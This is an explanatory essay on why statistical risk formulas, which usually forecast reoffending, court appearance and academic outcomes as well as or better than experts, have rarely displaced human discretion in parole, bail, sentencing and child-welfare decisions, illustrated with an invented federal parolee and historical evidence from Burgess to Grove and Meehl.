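# Why demonstrated actuarial superiority has not displaced human discretion in public decisions

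## Formulas, human judgment and who holds the decision

Actuarial prediction, also called statistical prediction, is forecasting by a fixed rule. Someone records a set of facts about a person and applies the rule to get a number that reflects how often similar people went on to reoffend, miss a court date or drop out of a course. Clinical judgment is forecasting by a person who considers the facts and reaches a view. The word "clinical" comes from psychology, where Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the two methods started a long debate, but the term applies to the judgments of parole examiners, judges and social workers as well as therapists.

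In nearly every comparison since the 1920s, formulas have forecast human behaviour at least as well as experts, and often better. Yet parole boards, judges and child-welfare workers still make most of the decisions that depend on such forecasts, and those who are given a formula's score can usually ignore it. Grove and Meehl (1996) complained in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that 66 years of consistent findings had not changed how most professionals made judgments.

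### Two ways of combining the same facts

Carl Dorsey, an invented prisoner, is 34 and applies for parole from a US federal prison in 1974. He is serving a sentence for mail theft. He has two earlier convictions and one prior prison term, which began when he was 22, and he has never had parole revoked. He was addicted to heroin for some years. He finished high school, had no steady work in the two years before his arrest, and plans to live with his brother.

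The United States Board of Parole had recently begun to use a checklist, the salient factor score, for cases like his. In *Parole Decision-Making*, Hoffman and Beck (1974) describe building it for the Board from 66 variables in prison files. They kept the variables that were associated with success or failure after release, then dropped some, such as arrests that never led to a conviction, because using them against a prisoner seemed unethical. The nine remaining items gave a total score from 0 to 11, with higher scores indicating a better chance of success after release.

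Dorsey gets 1 of 2 possible points for his two convictions and 1 of 2 for his one prison term. He gets a point each for having been at least 18 when first locked up, for an offence that did not involve car theft, for his clean parole record and for finishing school. He gets none for his heroin use, his missing work record or his plan to live with his brother, since the last item counts only living with a spouse or children. His total is 6. In the groups on which Hoffman and Beck tested the checklist, 79.1 percent of released prisoners with 6 to 8 points had a "favorable outcome", meaning that for two years they got no new sentence of sixty days or more, did not go back to prison for breaking parole conditions, and had no outstanding warrant for absconding.

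A parole examiner working clinically has the same file and has also met Dorsey. She may think that a brother with a garage and a job to offer counts for more than a marriage. She may also notice that he changes the subject when she asks about heroin. She weighs all this in her head, concludes that he is a poor risk, and might struggle to say how much each fact counted. Another examiner with the same file could easily disagree with her, whereas two clerks using the checklist should both arrive at 6.

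The methods differ in how they combine facts, not in how they collect them. Grove and Meehl insist on this distinction because critics of formulas so often miss it. A formula can include human impressions. For example, the examiner could rate Dorsey's candour from 1 to 5, and the rating could become a tenth item. One 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock even included psychiatrists' ratings of whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Conversely, a psychologist can interpret precise test scores intuitively. The distinction is not always clear. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) concede that an overall impression might count either as one more fact for the formula or as the result of someone already having combined the facts.

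Many professionals answer that they use both methods, but that works only until the two disagree. Dorsey's score puts him in the band that the Board labelled "good", while the examiner considers him a poor risk. The Board must either release him or keep him, so it has to choose which judgment to follow.

### From a forecast to a decision

Even if everyone accepted the 79 percent figure, it would not settle whether Dorsey should be released. Hoffman and Beck compared their score to a forecast of a 60 percent chance of rain, which helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The decision also depends on how much that person minds getting wet. Similarly, a parole board's decision depends on its threshold, the level of risk above which it refuses release.

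Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person marked as likely to fail who would have succeeded, and a false negative is a person marked as safe who fails. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of the whole group that fails. In Hoffman and Beck's test groups, 454 of 1,581 people failed, a base rate of 29 percent. Everyone in those groups had left prison, so their outcomes are known, and the published success rates can be used to calculate how different thresholds would have performed.

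| Policy | People refused | False positives (refused, would have succeeded) | False negatives (released, failed) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 454 | 71% |
| Refuse scores of 0 to 3 | 424 | 235 | 265 | 68% |
| Refuse scores of 0 to 5 | 895 | 557 | 116 | 57% |

Moving from the second policy to the third, which uses the same checklist, prevents 149 failures and keeps 322 more people in prison who would not have failed, a little over two for each failure prevented. A board cannot determine from the data whether that trade is worth making, especially as some of the "failures" only broke a condition of parole. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter". A strict judge and a lenient one could agree on every forecast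 and still disagree about whom to release.

In the last column, releasing everyone gives the most correct predictions because 55 percent of even the lowest-scoring people succeeded, so a prediction of failure was wrong more often than right. The checklist still gave information about who was riskier. Raw accuracy doesn't show this, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally and so favours always predicting the more common outcome. The problem gets worse as the bad outcome gets rarer. If fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts an offence is right more than 95 percent of the time.

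Researchers therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on a threshold, usually the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who failed as riskier than a randomly chosen person who succeeded, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Hoffman and Beck did not report an AUC, but their figures work out at about 0.67, so the checklist would rank such a pair correctly about two times in three.

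A tool can rank people well and still get the level of risk wrong. It is well calibrated if its forecast percentages match what happens, so that about 10 in 100 people given a 10 percent chance of reoffending do reoffend. Among people with 4 or 5 points, 60.8 percent succeeded in the group that Hoffman and Beck used to build the checklist, compared with 68.4 percent in the test groups. A board relying on the first figure would have overestimated these prisoners' risk, and the AUC would not have shown the error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of risk tools report calibration.

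### Who decides, and on what question

Forecasts of this kind enter public decisions at several points, and the official at each point has a different question to answer.

Soon after an arrest, a judge or other judicial officer decides the narrow question of whether the accused can go home until trial, and on what conditions. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, published by a US initiative that helps courts with pretrial reform, the officer needs reasonable assurance that the person will return to court and, where state law makes it relevant, will not endanger the community. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool, forecasts almost exactly these outcomes. It combines nine facts about age, charges and record into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence.

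A sentencing judge has the much broader task of deciding what punishment this person should get for this crime. The risk of another offence matters, but so do just retribution and deterrence, and a risk score measures neither. Two defendants with the same score may have done very different things.

Parole boards decide whether a prisoner who has served part of a sentence may serve the rest outside. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the salient factor score is meant to help assess whether an offender will "remain at liberty without violating the law". The federal guidelines of the 1970s combined that forecast with the severity of the offence in a grid of four risk bands by six offence levels, and each cell gave the customary range of time to serve. The checklist changed over the years, and the version in the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising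 Federal Prisoners* (2002) has six items, all drawn from criminal history and age at the offence, so Dorsey's schooling and his brother would no longer have mattered.

The person who makes a decision in practice is sometimes several steps removed from the body with the legal power to make it. In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, a parole case went from prison staff to a case analyst, then to an interviewer, and finally to the board. Dawes and colleagues report that the board departed from the interviewer's recommendation in one of 743 final decisions.

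Child-abuse screening comes at the start of a case. A hotline worker takes a report from a teacher, neighbour or relative and decides, often with a supervisor, whether the agency should investigate the family. Removing a child is a separate, later decision that normally involves a court. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes these workers' discretion, meaning their lawful power to choose among outcomes, as a mix of expertise and value judgment that they need when information is missing or contradictory. Deciding what a tool should predict is also harder here. A missed court date is a clear event, but *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) points out that a family can move in and out of stability several times, so it is unclear what would count as a success.

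In all these settings, other people have made choices before the official opens the file. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) separates the people who adopt a system, with some social goal in mind, from the person who makes the final decision in each case. In courts that use the PSA, for example, the scores alone do not indicate a release condition, so a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police draws up a grid that assigns a level of supervision to each pair of scores. This team largely makes the value judgment about where to set the threshold.

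### How much authority a score can have

A score has the weakest role when it serves only as information. APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes the PSA this way, saying that judges weigh it with everything else they know and that it "does not replace judicial discretion". A recommendation goes further by naming an outcome, as a Virginia sentencing tool introduced in 2003 does when it suggests diverting an offender from prison. The official can still disregard it, so both are forms of advisory use that formally leave the human in charge. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) raises the concern that in practice an official may lack the time or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" the output, or may follow the computer to limit his or her own responsibility. Judges seem to do the opposite. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of over-reliance in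 court studies and a high rate of overrides, which are decisions that depart from the score's recommendation.

A presumption allows departures from the formula but makes them harder. Under the federal parole guidelines of the 1970s, examiners who wanted to go outside the range for a case had to explain why and get another examiner's approval. They could also set aside the score itself if they thought it was substantially inaccurate and explained why in writing. Dorsey's examiner could have done so. Hoffman and Beck included this provision because a checklist might miss something important, such as a prisoner's attitude. The U.S. Parole Commission later described the time ranges as "merely guidelines". The pretrial grids contain a weaker presumption, and APPR advises courts to limit exceptions so that they do not undermine the rule. Some exceptions are hard to dispute. For example, a person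 with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, but many courts tell judges to consider closer supervision anyway.

With a gate, the score alone determines whether a person is considered. Dawes and colleagues describe one used by the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Dawes had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55 percent of the applicants whom the admissions committee considered and rejected, and none of those it accepted. The department adopted a cut-off and later published it so that people below the line could avoid the application fee. Some critics called this dehumanising. The committee still chose among the applicants above the line, but had no say over the rest. Louisiana has since adopted a gate of this kind to determine whom its parole board considers.

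In the most automated arrangement, the score alone determines the decision, as in a spam filter. Few public bodies let a score do this to a person, but Kentucky comes close. Its courts require staff to release low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, and the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page adds certain low-level felonies. Staff apply the criteria without contacting a judge. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) dates the mandatory version to January 2017. The rule provides only for automatic release, not detention, so when someone doesn't meet the criteria, staff must call a judge, who sees the score along with the charges and criminal record and decides on bail.

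## The evidence that formulas predict better than experts

### Burgess's parole tally

The earliest known contest between a formula and experts was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of men paroled from three Illinois prisons, and in 1928 he published a method that used 21 factors to predict which prisoners would break parole. Some factors came from the file, such as the offence, the man's age and his work record. Others were impressions. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, mention a psychiatrist's view of the man's personality and a "social type", which could be ne'er-do-well, gangster or hobo. They link such categories to the eugenic criminology of the period, which blamed most crime on people it considered inferior from birth.

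Burgess gave every factor the same weight. A man got one point for each factor on which men in his category had broken parole less often than the whole group, as Schuessler explains in *Parole Prediction* (1955). One of the 68 men with 16 points or more broke parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with four points or fewer.

Prison psychiatrists had also given opinions on the men, and later accounts disagree about how many psychiatrists and men there were. Grove and Meehl give three psychiatrists and 3,000 cases, and say that the figure of 1,000 in Meehl's 1954 book was a slip. But there were probably two psychiatrists, because Meehl's original passage, which Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives separate results for each of two. Both figures for the number of men have some basis. Burgess studied 3,000 men, 1,000 from each prison, but the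 groups in the score table that Schuessler reprints add up to 1,000.

Meehl and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht report different accuracy figures for the tally because they use different cutoffs from that table. Meehl wrote that 76 percent of its predictions of success and 69 percent of its predictions of failure were right, which are the figures when success is predicted for men with at least 7 points. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives 86 and 51 percent, the figures for a cutoff of at least 10.

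| Forecaster | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure | Men left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Some, number unknown |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Some, number unknown |
| Tally, success at 7 points or more | 76% | 69% | None |
| Tally, success at 10 points or more | 86% | 51% | None |

Meehl concluded that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and clearly worse at predicting failure. With the cutoff at 10 points, however, the tally predicts both outcomes at least as well as each psychiatrist. The tally also had to classify everyone, while the psychiatrists could call the difficult cases doubtful.

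The comparison overstates the tally's accuracy, because Burgess used the men's outcomes to decide which categories earned a point and then scored the same men. Grove and Meehl write that expert opinion had settled the favourable factors beforehand, which would have avoided the problem, but Schuessler's account and the table's headings contradict them. The distortion is probably small, because there were many cases and the scoring was simple.

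A bigger reservation is that the tally was not much better than no tool at all. Of the 1,000 men in the table, 71.5 percent kept to their parole, so predicting success for everyone would have been right that often. The tally with the line at 7 points was right 75.7 percent of the time. Schuessler reports that 22 parole tables from the following two decades made, on average, only 16 percent fewer errors than such a blanket prediction. He also describes a 1934 study in which a researcher asked Illinois inmates for their hunches about how fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 others could check 110 of the cases. The hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than the blanket prediction.

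### Sarbin's students and Meehl's review

Nobody knows how many of the 21 factors the Illinois psychiatrists took into account. Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades was more tightly controlled. He followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. A clerk predicted each student's grades by putting their high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation that Sarbin had derived from data on earlier students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades. They had the clerk's two numbers, several more test scores, inventories of the student's interests and personality, an interviewer's notes, and an eight-page form that covered topics such as hobbies and the books at home. A counsellor also interviewed each student before classes began.

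Sarbin compared the forecasts by their correlation with the grades, which is 0 if forecasts have no relation to the results and 1 if they match perfectly. For the 89 women, the correlation was 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the clerk. For the 73 men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Grove and Meehl call the men's difference significant, but Meehl had said in 1954 that neither difference was, and with 73 students a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Even if the two methods tied, the counsellors' extra tests and interviews had not made their forecasts more accurate than the clerk's.

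Meehl's book gathered between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one chooses them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because the original researchers had made a statistical error.

In some studies the formula won by a wide margin. One tested the 1941 electroshock scale, which combined 30 ratings of each patient. By the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, 81 percent of the scale's forecasts were correct, compared with 45 percent of the psychiatric staff's, even though the staff helped to judge the outcomes, which probably favoured their own forecasts. In another study, skilled readers of social-work cases rated specific features of each client's first interview. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the progress of new clients. The same readers' overall impressions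 of who would progress were no better than chance and did not agree with one another.

Other comparisons were close. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office competed with an equation to predict the grades of 100 students, and one of them beat it, though by a margin that could have been due to chance. In a study of 543 first-year students at another college, three of fourteen counsellors beat the equation, again not by a significant margin. When counsellors in that study were given the equation's forecast before making their own, their forecasts tended to be slightly less accurate than the equation's.

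Meehl was careful about what he concluded. In the passages that Pollock reproduces, he points out that nearly all the studies predicted success in training or school, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Many said little about how skilled the clinicians were, and only five reported results for individual clinicians, so a few gifted ones could have gone unnoticed among the average. Some researchers had also tested their equations on the same people whose data they had used to build them. Meehl thought Sarbin's earlier, sweeping claim for statistical methods was premature.

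### What 136 studies found

By the 1990s there were enough studies to look for areas where clinicians might do better. William Grove searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared a human forecast with a mechanical one on any question of health or human behaviour. He found 136 studies, containing 617 comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation and bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl summarised the results in 1996, and the full paper appeared in 2000.

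Grove included a study only if the clinicians and the formula had the same information, or if one had everything the other had and more. The formula never had more information than the clinicians, who had more in a majority of the studies. Grove also left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hardest cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done.

Some studies reported percentages correct and others correlations, so Grove converted the results to a common scale and took the median difference in each study. He counted a difference of at least 0.1 on that scale as a win for one side and anything smaller as a tie. Grove and Meehl explain that 0.1 is the difference between a clinician who is right 50 percent of the time and a formula that is right 60 percent of the time, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Each percentage point counts for more near the ends of the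 range, so a formula would need to be right about 95 percent of the time to beat a clinician who is right 90 percent of the time. Recht describes the cut-off as five percentage points, which is correct only near those ends. In the middle of the range, where forecasts of human behaviour often fall, a formula could be eight or nine points better and still tie.

By this standard the formula won 64 studies, tied 64 and lost 8. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find in the eight losses a kind of problem at which clinicians excelled, but those studies had no field or type of clinician in common. They attributed the losses to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how clinicians fared against the formula. Grove and Meehl also argue that a tie should go to the formula because it usually costs less. That is reasonable if the choice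 is only about forecasting, but the 64 ties are not evidence that the formula is more accurate. Its average advantage was modest, at about 10 percent according to the full paper, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues.

Two later reviews reached similar results. In a 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, as summarised by Recht, 52 percent of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 10 percent favoured clinicians and 38 percent were about equal. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, covers hiring and university admissions. They matched the information given to formulas and experts as closely as they could. The average correlation between predicted and actual job performance was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, many of whom knew the job and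 the organisation well. For grades, it was 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts.

In Dawes's research on graduate admissions, an equation using test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college correlated at 0.40 with how students later did. The admissions committee's average rating correlated at 0.19, although that figure rests on only 23 students.

The formula's advantage varied by outcome. For academic outcomes other than grades, such as finishing a degree, the averages were almost identical at 0.47 and 0.46, and in one sample of 38 students the faculty's ratings were much more accurate than the formula. An equation also tends to predict better on the data used to fit it than on new people. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though experts did not do better than the formula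 on either.

### Where experts lose accuracy

Kuncel and colleagues explain these results with a method psychologists use to analyze judgments. Suppose a researcher records how Dorsey's parole examiner rates 300 prisoners, along with the facts in each file. The researcher can then calculate how much weight she gives on average to earlier convictions, drug use and other facts, and build an equation with those weights. This equation is a model of the examiner. It applies her own habits of judgment the same way every time and contains no information about who went on to reoffend.

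In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that a model of this kind predicted better than the experts it imitated, and Kuncel and colleagues describe this as one of the most striking and consistent findings in the field. The result is strange because everything in the model came from the expert. She and the model differ only when she departs from her usual weights. She might do so for a good reason, such as a convincing letter from an employer, or because she is tired or still annoyed by the previous prisoner. Since the model usually predicts better than she does, these departures must do more harm than good on average. Kuncel and colleagues report that what experts add beyond a simple formula typically has little or no predictive value.

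Consistency is therefore a large part of the formula's advantage. Experts also tend to choose worse weights, giving too much to whatever stands out. Kuncel and colleagues suggest, as a question for research, that interviewers may respond to a candidate's manner even when it is unrelated to later performance. A formula that leaves out manner cannot make that mistake, but it can include other irrelevant items, so it matters that someone checks the items against outcomes.

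The weights in a formula do not have to be very good. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that a simple weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power when its weights change, as long as each fact still counts in the same direction, for or against the person. With Bernard Corrigan, he found that even randomly chosen weights could work well under that condition. This is because the facts in a file tend to go together. A man with many convictions is also more likely to have gone to prison young and broken parole before, so doubling the weight on one of these facts changes few people's places in the ranking. An early study of 1,192 parole cases in Minnesota, which Schuessler describes, found a correlation of 0.92 between weighted and unweighted scores. Another researcher cut Burgess's 21 factors to 12 without losing predictive power. Carefully chosen weights still help somewhat, since in Grove's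 136 studies weighted equations did better against clinicians than plain sums did.

Experts often say that a formula like this misses patterns because a simple sum treats each fact separately. Heroin use might be a worse sign in a man with no job to go to, for example. But a formula can include such combinations too. Grove and Meehl found that, apart from one very large study, including them increased a formula's lead over clinicians by only about two percentage points. If the patterns carried much information, the increase should have been larger.

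### Does scoring by averages decide the result?

Recht accepts all this evidence. His objection is that the outcome was close to inevitable once everyone agreed on how to score the contest.

He begins with the kind of problem Meehl studied. The outcome is one of a few possibilities, such as keeping or breaking parole, and both forecasters work from the same recorded facts. Each forecast is penalized according to how far it was from what happened, and the forecaster with the lower average penalty is judged better.

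Now sort the people into groups whose recorded facts are identical. Call one such set of facts x, the number of people who share it nₓ, and the proportion of them who have the outcome qₓ. A forecaster who relies only on the recorded facts has no basis for treating two members of a group differently, so everyone in it gets the same forecast, pₓ. If there are N people altogether, and S(p, y) is the penalty for forecasting p when the outcome is y (1 if it happens and 0 if not), then:

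average penalty = the sum over all groups of (nₓ / N) × [qₓ × S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(pₓ, 0)]

Each group contributes its own term, so the forecaster can minimise the total by minimising each bracket separately. The only fact about the group's members in the bracket is qₓ, the rate of the outcome among them, so the best forecast depends only on that rate and the penalty rule. If the score is the number of correct yes-or-no predictions, the best forecast is whichever outcome is more common in the group.

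Another common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Take 100 prisoners whose checklist answers all match Dorsey's, and suppose that 79 of them succeed. Forecasting a 79 percent chance of success for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.166, the lowest possible for any single forecast. Forecasting 50 percent gives 0.250, and forecasting 100 percent gives 0.210. An examiner who says 99 percent for half of the men and 59 percent for the other half, with no real basis for the difference, gets 0.206. Her forecasts also average 79 percent, but varying them without a real basis raises her average penalty.

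Nobody knows these rates in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the rates among earlier prisoners are a good estimate. Actuarial prediction consists of using that estimate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of how to measure success determines the best method.

The argument is sound, but it proves less than Meehl and Grove found. It relies on a best rule that nobody could write down without first seeing all the outcomes. Burgess had to use a rough approximation. His twenty-one items, worth a point each, can combine in about two million ways, so few of his men can have shared exactly the same answers, and he could not look up the rate for each combination. Only evidence can show whether a rough approximation beats a trained psychiatrist. The proof also doesn't rule out a person who estimates the rates well mentally, as one of the Harvard deans may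 have done.

The proof also assumes that both sides have the same facts, whereas in most of Grove's studies the experts had more. An expert with extra facts can beat the best formula. Suppose the examiner's interviews let her pick out 20 of the 100 men, of whom only half will succeed. She could forecast 50 percent for them and 86 percent for the rest, and her penalty would fall to 0.145. Experts had this opportunity in study after study but seldom clearly beat the formula, a result that no scoring rule guaranteed. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice a rare and decisive fact, but he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word," in the sense that someone should keep count of how often such insights prove right.

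The assumption that the future resembles the past causes more trouble in practice. Schuessler describes a table that Illinois drew up in 1938 from 9,000 parole cases. Men paroled in the next two years broke parole, on average, about 13 percent less often than the table predicted. A federal table from the 1930s did worse, and its steady progression from low to high risk became erratic among prisoners released only months later. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin found that he could keep the Illinois table reasonably accurate by revising it every year with the latest results. Recht warns that many institutions don't do this, and that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades. An attentive expert might notice a change before an old formula reflected it, but Kuncel and colleagues knew of no evidence that this happens in hiring.

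Recht also objects to averages because a person facing a decision cares more about his own case. This is true of Dorsey, but it gives him little reason to prefer the examiner's forecast. Any forecast about him has to draw on experience with other people, so he is better off with the method that is right more often about men like him, unless he has reason to think the examiner knows something the formula leaves out. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made a similar point to doctors in 1952, arguing that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's own experience would be as useless as the statistician's figures.

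Recht's stronger argument is that a doctor or trial judge may be pursuing benefits that the score does not count. Meehl's conclusion applies to questions with a short list of possible answers, and he thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. A study that scores forecasts of parole violations can establish who forecasts them better without establishing that avoiding violations is all a parole board should care about.

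## How far parole, bail, sentencing and child welfare adopted risk scores

Many public agencies have adopted risk scores, although Grove and Meehl complained that professionals had ignored decades of findings that favoured formulas. US courts and agencies now use the scores at almost every stage from arrest to parole, and some child-abuse hotlines use them too, but very few of these bodies have decided cases by score alone.

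### Illinois and the first prison actuaries

Illinois, whose parole system worked badly, was the first state to use a parole formula. Harcourt (2003) reports in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* that in the mid-1920s a supervisor and three assistants were responsible for parole in a system holding more than seven thousand prisoners. They spent two or three minutes with each man and skimmed his disorganized file. Burgess and his colleagues wrote that the few who got parole were "guessed out of" prison. A 1927 law enlarged the board to ten people, who usually talked to a prisoner three or four times before his final parole. Even then, statements from trial judges and prosecutors influenced the board most, and many files showed that a lawyer or politician was working on the prisoner's behalf.

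The Illinois parole board began using Burgess's tally in 1932–33, and a 1933 law provided for sociologists and actuaries to make a prediction about every man up for parole. Ferris Laune became "Sociologist and Actuary" at Joliet prison. By 1939 the board had three such specialists, who wrote a report, known as a "prognasio", on each prisoner's chances on parole. These reports were for information only, and the board could disregard them.

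The board had some reason to want more than the tally. Its chairman had told Burgess's team that members also considered a prisoner's attitude, the trades he had learned and whether he had served long enough to deter others. The tally could not help with most of this because, as Stevenson and Cox point out, nearly all of Burgess's factors were known at about the time of sentencing. The only factor that could indicate whether a man had reformed was his punishment record in prison.

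Other states were slow to follow. Harcourt finds that only one state besides Illinois was using statistical prediction in parole decisions as of 1961. *Underpinning* (Gault, 1933), a note in a criminology journal, reported that New Jersey had adopted prediction and that Minnesota was applying it informally with an error of only two percent. If both are right, at least one of those states had stopped by 1961. The Minnesota figure is hard to believe, because most tables of the period were only slightly more accurate than predicting success for everyone.

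Harcourt blames a shortage of money for the dominance of clinical judgment in the early decades. Many parole systems had almost no staff, and California had only one parole officer until the 1930s. Lack of money explains the 1920s better than the 1950s, because once someone had put the files in order, Burgess's method required only addition. The score California later adopted used four factors: earlier prison terms, type of offence, escapes and race.

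### The federal guideline grid

The US Board of Parole gave its score more authority than Illinois had, mainly to make decisions more consistent. The US Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* describes the salient factor score as part of a 1970s effort to structure discretion and make decisions more equal. In October 1972 the Board began a pilot that came to include explicit guidelines, written reasons and a right of appeal (Hoffman 2003, *History of the Federal Parole System*). In 1976 Congress wrote these features into law and renamed the Board the US Parole Commission.

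The guidelines were the grid of offence levels and risk bands, which gave ranges of months for prisoners who behaved well in prison. By 1983 the grid had eight offence levels, up from six. Hoffman and Beck, who by then worked for the Commission, published it in the journal Federal Probation (1985). Four of the rows for adults are below, each with an example offence.

| Offence category | Score 8 to 10 | Score 6 or 7 | Score 4 or 5 | Score 0 to 3 |
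|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: theft of less than $2,000 | up to 6 months | 6–9 | 9–12 | 12–16 |
| Three: theft of $2,000 to $20,000 | 10–14 | 14–18 | 18–24 | 24–32 |
| Five: robbery | 24–36 | 36–48 | 48–60 | 60–72 |
| Seven: arson causing serious injury | 52–80 | 64–92 | 78–110 | 100–148 |

Suppose Carl Dorsey, the invented mail thief, had stolen $5,000 and applied for parole under this version. The checklist had changed since 1974 and now ran from 0 to 10. He would get 1 point for his two convictions, 1 for his single prison term and 2 for being over 25 at the time of the theft. If he had left prison at least three years before the theft and was no longer on parole, he would get 2 more. His heroin use would again earn him no points. His total would then still be 6, and he could expect to serve 14 to 18 months.

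With the worst possible score, Dorsey would have served 24 to 32 months. A robber with Dorsey's score of 6 would have served 36 to 48 months. The seriousness of the offence could therefore change a release date much more than the risk score could, even in a system built around that score.

Hoffman and Beck reported that 83 to 86 percent of decisions at first hearings in fiscal years 1980 to 1982 complied with the grid. In the rest, examiners used their power to depart from it. Decisions counted as complying if the length of the sentence forced a release date outside the range. The high rate is weak evidence that examiners trusted the forecast over their own judgment, because the grid set out customary terms and following it often meant doing what the Board would probably have done anyway.

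Hoffman and Beck also checked whether different people applying the same rules would place a prisoner in the same cell. Researchers rescored 100 cases from 1982 without seeing what the examiners had done. By the Commission's own count, the two groups chose the same risk band in 95 cases and the same range of months in 86. They disagreed more often about how serious the offence was than about the risk score. In three of the 14 cases where the ranges differed, the researchers' range clearly called for a significantly different decision. The US General Accounting Office, the federal audit agency, had alleged much worse problems after reviewing 30 cases, but Hoffman and Beck objected that the auditors had deliberately picked difficult ones.

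The grid's success helped to end federal parole. Hoffman writes that this success was a substantial part of the reason Congress decided in 1984 to create guidelines for judges. Those guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987, and people who commit federal crimes after that date serve fixed terms without parole. According to Harcourt, the new Sentencing Commission studied the salient factor score when it designed its criminal history categories. A defendant's category and the seriousness of the offence together give a narrow range of months, which bound judges until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. A long record can justify a longer sentence as a matter of blame as well as risk, so it is hard to say how much of the categories' effect on sentences was due to predicted risk.

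Illinois had already abolished parole release in the late 1970s. In both the Illinois and federal systems, the formula was no longer used for its original purpose because legislators abolished the decision it informed. Neither system let the formula replace the board. The federal score remained in limited use. The Parole Commission kept its authority over people who had offended before the federal change, and in 1998 it also took over parole decisions for prisoners from the District of Columbia. In 2014, the Code of Federal Regulations still required the commission to score those prisoners.

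Most states kept their parole boards. By 2017 a majority of paroling authorities had adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk tools, according to *The Future of Parole in America* (2017). Most risk tools in criminal justice remain fairly simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one in use that relied on advanced machine learning. Pennsylvania's parole board uses it, and it is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The board still decides whom to release, as boards do almost everywhere, although in Louisiana a score determines whom the board may consider.

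### Bail and sentencing

Risk scores have spread furthest in pretrial release decisions. Stevenson and Cox report that more than 1,000 counties, about a third of those in the United States, use a pretrial risk tool of some kind to help decide on bail or detention. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the best known. Kentucky adopted it statewide in 2013, and New Jersey did so in 2017 as part of a wider bail reform. The PSA is easy to use, which has probably helped it spread. Its developers seem to have estimated the weights statistically and then rounded them to whole numbers, so staff can add up the score by hand.

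Nearly all of these places kept the score advisory. Kentucky, which automatically releases some low- and moderate-risk people, remains unusual. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that the vast majority of jurisdictions with pretrial tools generally cannot require judges to follow them. Of the judges studied, 15 percent followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. The same score could therefore have much more influence in one courtroom than in another.

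Stevenson and Cox count at least 27 states that use risk assessment at sentencing. Virginia was one of the first. After it abolished parole in the 1990s, its legislature asked for a way to divert the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders to other sentences. Courts across the state were using the resulting worksheet by 2003. It assigns points for facts such as age and criminal record. If the total is low enough, it recommends an alternative such as probation or jail, which the judge can reject.

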